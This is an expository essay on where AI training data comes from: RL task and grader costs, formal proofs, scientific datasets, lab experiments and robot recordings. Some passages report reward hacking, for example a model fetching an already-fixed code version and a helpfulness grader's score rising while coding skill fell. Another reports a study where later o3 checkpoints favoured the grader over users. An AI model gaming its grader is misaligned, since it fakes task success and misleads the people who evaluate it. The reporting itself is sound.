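In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the scores are information that the training text didn't contain. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests.

Storing this kind of data costs almost nothing, and producing it mostly takes computing power. Good tasks and reliable graders are harder to get. Mathematics and programming have plenty of both, but in fields such as research an expert may need days to judge one result.

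### One step of training

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets 4 right. Correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A method that DeepSeek developed, called group relative policy optimisation, then gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

A correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or 1.73, and a wrong one has −0.58. The training algorithm makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It doesn't separate the good lines of a solution from the bad ones, so if a correct attempt contains a mistake that happened not to matter, that mistake becomes more likely too. The method needs many attempts for these effects to average out.

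| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | None to penalise |

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from attempts the developer paid for.

Developers therefore look for tasks that a model can solve only sometimes. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of solving the task at least once in 16 attempts, and a 92 percent chance in 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent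 of the time. Tasks stop being useful as models improve, so developers have to keep finding harder ones.

### DeepSeek's example

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this kind of training in unusual detail. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first showing it human solutions. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model, called R1-Zero, attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Its share of correct answers on AIME, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

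R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the verdicts would fit in 670 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The attempts themselves were much longer. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, they came to about 43 billion tokens, which would fit on $7 worth of disk space.

Computing for R1-Zero cost $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 4 cents per attempt, or about $5 per million tokens at the assumed attempt length. Pretraining the original model would have cost about $4.6 million by the formula used earlier. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments.

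People had to supply the questions and a way to check the answers. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 checkable questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, although its step counts imply that R1-Zero used more than twice as many. Excluding programming, the listed questions total about 13 million tokens, roughly a millionth the size of the pretraining text.

Checking the programming answers took extra work, because competition websites keep their test cases private. DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new tests. DeepSeek then threw out tests that correct human solutions failed, and chose tests that caught known wrong solutions. The automatic grader therefore depended on correct and incorrect solutions that people had already written.

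DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where evaluating each attempt takes a long time. The finished R1 model scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 39.2 percent for DeepSeek's earlier chat model, V3. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the gain was smaller, from 42.0 to 49.2 percent.

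Reinforcement learning still requires text. DeepSeek believes its pretrained model already had much of the potential to reason, because the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code. A model pretrained without such text would rarely produce a correct attempt for reinforcement learning to reward.

### More compute or more tasks?

Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of recent progress. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came entirely from later training. If this outside analysis is right, OpenAI made great progress without a larger pretraining dataset.

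Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to how results improve with compute:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, C is the compute used, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a developer gets 90 percent of the possible gain with nine times M and 99 percent with 99 times M. The team found that a curve fitted to the early part of a training run closely predicted the rest.

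Near the ceiling, more compute barely improves performance, so the developer has to change the tasks, the model or the training method to make further progress. The team found that some methods that look better with little compute end up worse with a lot.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits similar laws but argues that not every environment has them. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. So a developer can't assume that a curve measured on maths problems will hold for office work.

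Variety seems to matter more than the number of tasks. *RLVE* (2025) found that training on more kinds of environment improved results in environments the model had never seen, and that more data from the same environments was not enough. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread across four types of task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the synthetic problems did better than one trained on the real problems on maths tests, which neither set covered, and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts.

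These results are encouraging for developers, because a program can generate many of these problems cheaply. But the programming comparison used a small model and tasks close to ordinary coding. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents need experience of worlds with different rules, and that their performance often collapses when the rules change. It describes the bottleneck as shifting from model capacity to the supply of experience, but it argues for a research programme more than it measures what limits progress.

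### What tasks and graders cost

Barber and Denain collected prices from people in the industry, and some from earlier reports:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Compute used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

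A copy of a website or product can support hundreds of tasks. Suppliers charge four to five times as much if they sell a task or environment to only one laboratory.

The task in this table usually costs less than the compute spent on it, whereas ordinary prose costs far more to write than to train on. But the $2,400 figure comes from Mechanize, a company that sells tasks, and is far above the $1 to $2.50 per question that DeepSeek spent in 2025. Part of the difference may come from how Mechanize values compute. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses the price that customers pay for a model's output, which is likely to be well above the cost of running the chips.

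Mechanize argues that laboratories waste compute if they spend much less than $500 per task, and it expected that figure to rise about fivefold within a year. The company benefits if laboratories believe this, but the reasoning is sound. When a training run costs $2,400 per task, saving $400 on each task is a bad deal if it makes the run even a fifth less useful.

Total spending also suggests that compute is the larger expense. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Even if each task took a gigabyte, they would all fit on 34 large hard drives costing about $41,000 in total.

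Barber and Denain call tasks a key bottleneck, even though tasks cost much less than compute. One possible reason is that laboratories can't get many more good tasks at the current price. A founder told them that maintaining quality while scaling up was the biggest bottleneck, and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Another said that only this difficulty kept the company from earning more. Other interviewees complained about contractors who used a language model to do the work, and about buggy copies of websites. Many of the interviewees sell tasks, so they have some reason to emphasise how hard it is to make good ones.

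Creating tasks already takes a lot of human labour. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier says that its network provided 2.5 million hours of expert work in one quarter. That equals about 5,000 people working full time for a single company.

Graders have to be very accurate when tasks are hard. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 percent of its attempts, and the grader mistakenly passes 2 percent of the failures. About half of the rewarded attempts are then wrong. The problem usually gets worse during training, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader mistakenly accepts. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. In one example, a model asked to fix a bug could look up a later version of the code that already contained the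 fix.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

A proof assistant such as Lean can solve the grading problem that led DeepSeek to leave out proofs. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in Lean's programming language, and a computer checks every step. The computer rejects invalid proofs however convincing they look, but people still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant.

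On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude's task was to turn known mathematics into a form a computer could check. Mathematicians had been working on methods to do this for about two decades.

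Four days later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026), equivalent to one agent working for a century.

The source of the idea for the solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a person's idea was still part of the scarce input.

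Models have also made rapid progress on proofs about software. Programmers often look for bugs by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can miss a rare input, but a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

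Claude's proofs for 123 open source libraries run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that they cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but they don't guarantee that a library does what its users want.

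Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may have contributed to these results. OpenAI trained o1 on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and Barber and Denain report that laboratories have since expanded the range of tasks and the compute. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published what tasks it used to train the models behind these proofs, and better pretraining may also have contributed.

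Automatic checking also helps after training. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and the checker can discard the failures without anyone reading them. Even a model that had never trained on proofs would benefit. The 2026 results are therefore very good evidence that AI can progress quickly on tasks a computer can easily check, but weaker evidence that the training data were the reason.

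### Open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research measure only tasks with an easily checked result.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

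The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

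The experiment is convincing about those two projects, but two is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team tested the agents at only one point in time, so the experiment can't show whether the gap is growing. Newer models have come out since.

The results don't prove that a lack of training data caused the failures either. A model might do badly at research because developers can't score research well enough to train on it, or because six-day projects are harder than most verifiable tasks. The Navier–Stokes result makes difficulty alone a less likely explanation, since that problem was extremely hard but had a checkable answer.

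### Can models do the grading?

If a lack of graders is the problem, developers could have one model grade another's open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this approach. Their agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems that the human experts later did. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision.

But all of those drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To be useful in training, a grader also has to recognise the better attempts. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and a careless grader might reward that.

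DeepSeek used models to grade general tasks such as writing and answering questions. R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage of training. A model also judged that test, so the result is partly circular. However, human voters on the website Chatbot Arena also ranked R1 joint first in January 2025.

DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the score from the helpfulness grader kept rising while the model got worse at programming. DeepSeek concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remained an unsolved problem for tasks without a reliable grader.

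Training may also make models more inclined to do what their grader favors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. A grader that is accurate at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the model learns its weaknesses.

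Human experts are harder to fool but far too expensive to use for every attempt. If reviewing a research paper took an expert two days at $100 an hour, each verdict would cost $1,600. As many verdicts as R1-Zero received would cost about $8.5 billion.

Time would be just as serious a problem. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, one after another. If each step took six days, that many would take 171 years, and even 400 would take more than six years. Developers can break a long project into shorter tasks that a program can check, but someone still has to decide which tasks are worth doing, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were poor at that kind of decision.

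## Scientific instruments as a source of training data

Scientific instruments produce far more bytes than writers do. Over ten years, the Rubin Observatory's raw images will take up about a hundred times as much disk space as all the distinct usable text on the web. But the scientific datasets that have improved AI most are fairly small, and people checked or processed them carefully. The best example is an archive of protein structures that would fit on a laptop and would cost over $20 billion to replace.

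Here are four scientific datasets and an AI system trained on each:

| Dataset | Size | Estimated cost of creation | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 1.4 terabytes in 2023 | $21 billion | AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Often as accurate as lower-resolution experiments |
| Genomes from public archives | 9 trillion bases, or about 2 terabytes | $67 million to $400 million for the whole public archive | Evo 2 (2025) | Near the bottom of a ranking for predicting the effects of protein mutations |
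| Reconstructed weather records | About 54 terabytes | About $11 billion for one of many satellite programmes | GraphCast (2023) | Beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of measures |
| Sky images and spectra | About 20 terabytes | Over $100 million for one of five surveys | AION-1 (2025) | Good results from few labelled examples |

The costs cover different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Storage costs are trivial in every case. All four datasets would fit on three 30-terabyte hard drives, which cost about $3,600 at the August 2026 price.

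### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To measure the shape, laboratory staff usually purify the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystals and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. This could once take years, but for small proteins it now takes days to weeks. Electron microscopes can be used to measure shapes without crystals, and they account for a growing share of new structures.

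The Protein Data Bank has collected these structures since 1971. It held 10,000 in 1999, 100,000 in 2014 and more than 230,000 in early 2025. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, from the archive's American data centre, puts the cost of replacing the collection at over $20 billion, assuming $100,000 per structure. The estimate is suspiciously round and comes from an organisation with an interest in showing that its archive is valuable. Even if it were ten times too high, the data would still have cost over a billion dollars per terabyte.

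Keeping the data costs very little by comparison. In 2023 the American centre spent about $10 per structure to preserve the archive, and about $420 to check and process each new one. The checking probably helps make the archive so useful for AI. Since 2008, anyone who submits an X-ray structure has had to include the underlying measurements, so that software and staff can check the proposed atoms against them.

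DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on these structures. In 2020 it easily won a competition in which teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind had entered a much less accurate version of AlphaFold in 2018. According to RCSB PDB, the archive grows by nearly 10 percent a year. At that rate, it would have grown by only about a fifth between the two entries. Most of the improvement must have come from a better method, although no method would have worked without the structures.

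AlphaFold 2 also relied on cheap sequence data. For each protein, it searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together across those relatives, they probably touch when the chain folds. The model learned from measured structures how to turn such patterns into shapes, which made millions of existing sequences more useful.

DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. Measuring that many at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion. A prediction is worth less than a measurement, especially for proteins that change shape or have few known relatives, but the predictions are still a large gain from 1.4 terabytes of data.

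### Does more raw sequence help?

Resequencing the 67 petabases of DNA in the public archives would cost $67 million at Ultima's launch price, or about $400 million at NHGRI's 2022 price, not counting sample collection. The protein structures cost more than a million times as much per byte to create as the DNA data.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion bases, or one for every 7,000 in the public archives. The developers had good reason to leave out most of the rest, since raw archives contain many copies of the same genomes. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next base, much as a language model predicts the next word. Protein language models do something similar with amino acids.

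Researchers can test these models without giving them any laboratory results. If a model assigns a much lower probability to a mutated sequence than to the original, the mutation is probably harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. Researchers then compare the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of how well each mutated protein works.

On this test, making models bigger stopped improving results some time ago. The researcher Pascal Notin found that the performance of protein models levels off after one billion parameters and declines after five billion, according to a blog post by arogozhnikov (2026). Evo 2 and its predecessor, which train on DNA, rank near the bottom. Very simple methods that combine related sequences with 3D structure beat protein models with billions of parameters.

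The ranking is fairly strong evidence that even a huge amount of sequence data can't replace structural data. It doesn't cover everything Evo 2 can do, though. The model can also analyse the parts of a genome that don't code for proteins, and its developers reported good results at identifying harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, also found that performance declines beyond a certain model size. They report that model size, training data and chance can all make the likelihoods a model assigns to protein sequences a worse guide to how well the proteins work. This is plausible because a database reflects what biologists chose to sequence as well as what evolution kept. If it contains thousands of nearly identical copies of one bacterial protein, a large model can learn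 to assign a high probability to that exact protein and a low probability to harmless changes.

*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) is the most direct test of whether training on more protein sequences helps. It compares 14 models with the same design, each trained on the sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Each model was scored against 213 sets of laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The best model averaged only 0.38. Performance fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences. New sequences were also increasingly similar to old ones.

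Laboratory measurements helped much more. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the team trained a simple predictor on the model's output and 10 percent of the measurements for a protein, and to about 0.675 with 80 percent of the measurements.

These figures exaggerate the value of the measurements, because the team split the mutations into training and test sets at random. Different mutations at the same position in a protein often have similar effects, so a predictor can do well by learning which positions are sensitive. A predictor given only the mutation itself did better than those using the language models until there were a lot of measurements. Its correlation dropped to nearly zero on positions left out of training. On this harder test, predictors that used the language models still improved with more measurements, but did not consistently benefit from more recent sequence data.

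Sequence data did help with one well-studied protein, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin. The correlation rose from about 0.25 for the earliest models to more than 0.6 for the latest. Training on a single laboratory experiment gave about 0.6 whichever model the team used. But the experiments on this enzyme tested nearly the same mutations, so the training data already included measurements for most of the mutations used to test the predictor.

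Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models haven't run out of useful sequence data. That may be right, particularly for proteins with many known relatives, for which predictions tended to improve most. But they did only one training run per year, so some of the variation in results could be due to chance. The evidence for collecting more laboratory measurements is much better than that for collecting another billion sequences.

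### Reconstructed weather

Weather forecasting is the clearest success for AI trained on large amounts of instrument data, but that data was heavily processed first. Satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations measure different things at different times and leave big gaps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combines their records in a process called reanalysis. A physics-based model predicts the weather a few hours ahead, software corrects the prediction to fit the observations, and the next prediction starts from the corrected version. The result is a complete and consistent record of the atmosphere over several decades.

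DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of this record. At each of about a million points on the globe, it used 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for every six hours. At four bytes per value, that comes to

227 × 1,038,240 × 4 bytes × 4 times a day × 365.25 days × 39 years ≈ 54 terabytes.

GraphCast then beat the European Centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. It could do this even though a physics-based model had helped produce its training data, because the reanalysis also contained observations of the weather that followed.

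The observations were very expensive. The American GOES-R programme, which built four weather satellites, has a lifetime budget of about $11 billion and is only one of many sources. Governments paid for these instruments to forecast the weather and monitor the climate, so AI developers got the data almost free.

A developer can extend this record only as fast as the weather happens, and each new year adds less than 3 percent to the existing 39. That probably matters little for ordinary days, since the record contains thousands of them, but a storm that hits a region once a century may not appear at all. More detailed measurements of the same years can't supply a missing storm, although simulated weather might.

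### Sky images

Astronomers have plenty of images, but few come with labels such as a galaxy's type or mass. In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys, including Sloan. The models learned by predicting hidden parts of an observation from the rest. For example, they might predict a galaxy's spectrum (its light split by wavelength) from its image.

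Training was cheap. The largest model, with 3.1 billion parameters, took three and a half days on 288 H100 chips, which would cost about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It did no better than the smaller models at most tasks. Giving a model another kind of measurement helped much more than making it larger, as shown by the results for estimating the total mass of a galaxy's stars. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

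| Information about each galaxy | 300 million parameters | 3.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness in a few colours | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Brightness and images | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Brightness, images and spectra | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Astronomers probably derived the reference masses from spectra, so the comparison may somewhat favour spectra. Still, making the model ten times larger gained at most 0.04, while adding images gained at least 0.13. Taking the same kind of picture of more galaxies might have helped much less.

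Training on unlabelled observations reduced the number of labels needed. With only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, AION-1 correctly identified the shapes of at least 80 percent of galaxies, while models trained from scratch stayed below 70 percent. With about 6,400 labelled examples, the best version of AION-1 reached 87.2 percent. Another model, ZooBot, reached 89.6 percent after training on about 300,000 images labelled by volunteers. ZooBot had a large advantage because its labels came from a closely related task, but its result suggests that human labels can make up for having far fewer observations.

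### Would instrument data help a language model?

An AI developer that runs short of text could train on telescope images or DNA sequences instead. No one seems to have published a test of whether adding a large amount of raw instrument data to a general language model's training makes it better at unrelated tasks, but there are several reasons to expect little benefit.

Instrument data often contains few tokens for its size. AION-1 converts each galaxy image into 576 tokens. Its main collection of 122 million images therefore comes to about 70 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4. The images take up about 18 terabytes, enough space for 4.5 trillion tokens of text.

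Much of the detail in raw measurements is also noise, and scientists have already written down many of the conclusions that matter. A model can learn from a few sentences that the universe is expanding, but it would need many galaxy spectra to work that out, and some way to connect the spectra with the words. Raw DNA sequences have the same problem, because they contain no description of what the DNA does.

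Training a model on one kind of measurement can make it worse at predicting another, even a closely related one. When Parker and colleagues added a large set of stars to the training data, their models got worse at predicting observations from a galaxy survey. This may simply be because the models then trained less on galaxies. A general language model would face the same trade-off between telescope data and text.

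Transfer in the other direction has had mixed results. DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary images, identified 71.4 percent of galaxy shapes correctly, while a small model trained from scratch on galaxies identified 80.0 percent. General language models have done better with proteins. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports results on MotifBench, a computer-scored test in which models design proteins around a required structural feature. OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein model. The released GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

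It isn't clear how much protein data OpenAI's models had trained on, so this may not be transfer from text. But if the models learned biology mostly from papers and code, then measurements can improve a general model after scientists have explained them in writing.

### The laboratory as the bottleneck

A computer can score a protein design, but only a laboratory test can show whether the protein works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests in November 2026 of small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

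The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19 percent, according to 凤凰网, but some targets can be much harder than others. GPT-6's success rate was far higher when it only had to change part of an existing protein. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions attached to their targets. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 versions did. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, points out that binding is a long way from a working drug.

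These tests show why laboratory results are such an expensive kind of training data. Software had already screened the 322 designs, and nearly nine in ten still failed, so a developer can't safely use the software's verdict in place of the experiment. Yet the pass-or-fail results contain only about 160 bits of information, or 20 bytes. (Measurements of how strongly each protein attached would contain more.)

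Reinforcement learning would need far more test results than that. If a laboratory could test a protein for $100, matching the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero training would cost $530 million. Waiting weeks for each round of results would also make thousands of training steps impractical, so a developer would have to use much larger batches and learn more from each result.

Scientists also report that laboratory work is falling behind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and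 data collection.

The survey is decent evidence that many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. But its respondents came from online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI, and most of the survey team work for Google, which sells AI. A growing backlog could also mean that AI produces a lot of bad ideas. Leaving those untested would do little harm, provided that scientists could identify them.

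OpenAI's data fit the idea that AI helps least with physical work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. This is partly inevitable, since a chatbot can't do physical lab work.

A shortage of experiments slows science more directly than it slows AI. A language model can keep improving at mathematics and programming while drug candidates wait to be tested. The shortage limits AI progress where models need new experimental results to learn from. This is probably true of much of biology and less true of subjects that researchers can simulate accurately.

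Automated laboratories could make experiments cheaper, but there are few public figures on their output or cost. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, though other chemists disputed how many were new. No equivalent of NHGRI's cost curve seems to exist for experiments in general in 2025 and 2026. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder, and that these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

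DNA sequencing gives some hope that other laboratory work will get cheaper. It was also slow, but its price could collapse because a sequencing machine does the same thing to every sample. Tests of whether one protein attaches to another are also quite uniform, so they could plausibly get much cheaper too. A study of how a drug affects ageing in mice is less likely to become much cheaper, because researchers have to wait for the mice to grow old.

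## Robots: collecting experience of the physical world

Robot developers, like biologists, depend on slow physical work for much of their data. Language model developers could start with decades of writing from the web, but almost no one had recorded what a robot's cameras saw together with what its motors did, and this shortage has clearly held robotics back. Since 2025, however, companies have paid tens of thousands of people to record themselves doing chores and manual work, and robots have improved as these collections have grown. The recordings are cheap enough that computing power may soon cost more.

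### What a robot learns from

A training example for a robot pairs what it sensed with what it did next. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical format. Their model, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, receives a camera image, a written instruction such as "Fold the T-shirt" and the current positions of the robot's joints, and learns to predict a short sequence of arm and finger movements. Some robots can also record touch. Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the California company Figure, has fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026).

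Ordinary video doesn't record how hard a hand is squeezing, and it shows the fingers only as a flat picture, often with some of them hidden.

Software can estimate part of what is missing. Zheng and colleagues took video from head-mounted cameras, estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand, and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The estimates were noisy and did not include force, but they helped a lot. When the team trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

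### A gap of 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from remotely controlled robots then contained about one year of data, which many robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, matching the vision-language model's data would take 100,000 years.

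Text alone gives nearly the same answer. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute and never slept would need

(15 × 10^12 × 0.75) / (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 89,000 years.

The comparison assumes that a model learns about as much from an hour of robot data as from an hour of reading, and nobody knows whether that is true. If we count tokens instead, at a rough rate of 30 per second, 15 trillion tokens equal only about 16,000 years of video.

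The calculation also assumes that collection never speeds up, which was unlikely once companies decided that the data were valuable. Generalist, which develops AI for robots, claimed in its November 2025 announcement *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had collected 270,000 hours of data and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. In August 2026, Figure claimed in *Introducing Index* that people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second through its phone app. Both companies benefit from reporting large numbers, but Figure's claim is plausible because it works out to about seven hours a week for each of the app's 44,000 weekly users.

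One hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. The last two rows of the table assume each person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Rate of collection | Hours per year | Time to collect 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's assumption | 9,000 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 520,000 | 1,700 years |
| Figure, August 2026 | 16 million | 56 years |
| 100,000 people | 200 million | 4.4 years |
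| 1 million people | 2 billion | 5 months |

Goldberg could fairly object that Generalist and Figure mostly record people, while his estimate is about video paired with a robot's motor commands. But the arithmetic is the same if each of the 100,000 people steers a robot. If a robot and its operator cost $50 an hour, which is only a guess, collecting all the data would cost about $44 billion. Closing the gap therefore mainly takes money and recruitment, and the 100,000 years are a poor guide to when useful robots will arrive.

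### Four ways to create the data

The most direct method is remote operation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records data from its sensors and motors. This produces the right kind of data, but every hour of it requires a robot as well as a person. Generalist, which uses a rival method, rightly points out that operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, see poorly and have to cope with delays, so they move slowly and awkwardly.

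People can work faster with their own hands. Figure's contributors film themselves at home or at work, while Generalist's wear "data hands". *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes these as wearable pincers that capture small movements. The pincers partly solve the problem of converting human movements into robot ones, because a robot can have a similarly shaped gripper. Dyna Robotics claims to have trained a model on over a million hours of first-person human video and plans to reach 10 million.

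These recordings seem to be cheap. Figure said in August that it had paid contributors $15 million in about four months. If contributors had uploaded at the August rate throughout, they would have supplied about 5 million hours, which works out to $3 an hour. Uploads were growing, so the true total was probably lower and the price per hour higher. Even $3 is more than 35 times the cost of the disk space for an hour of video.

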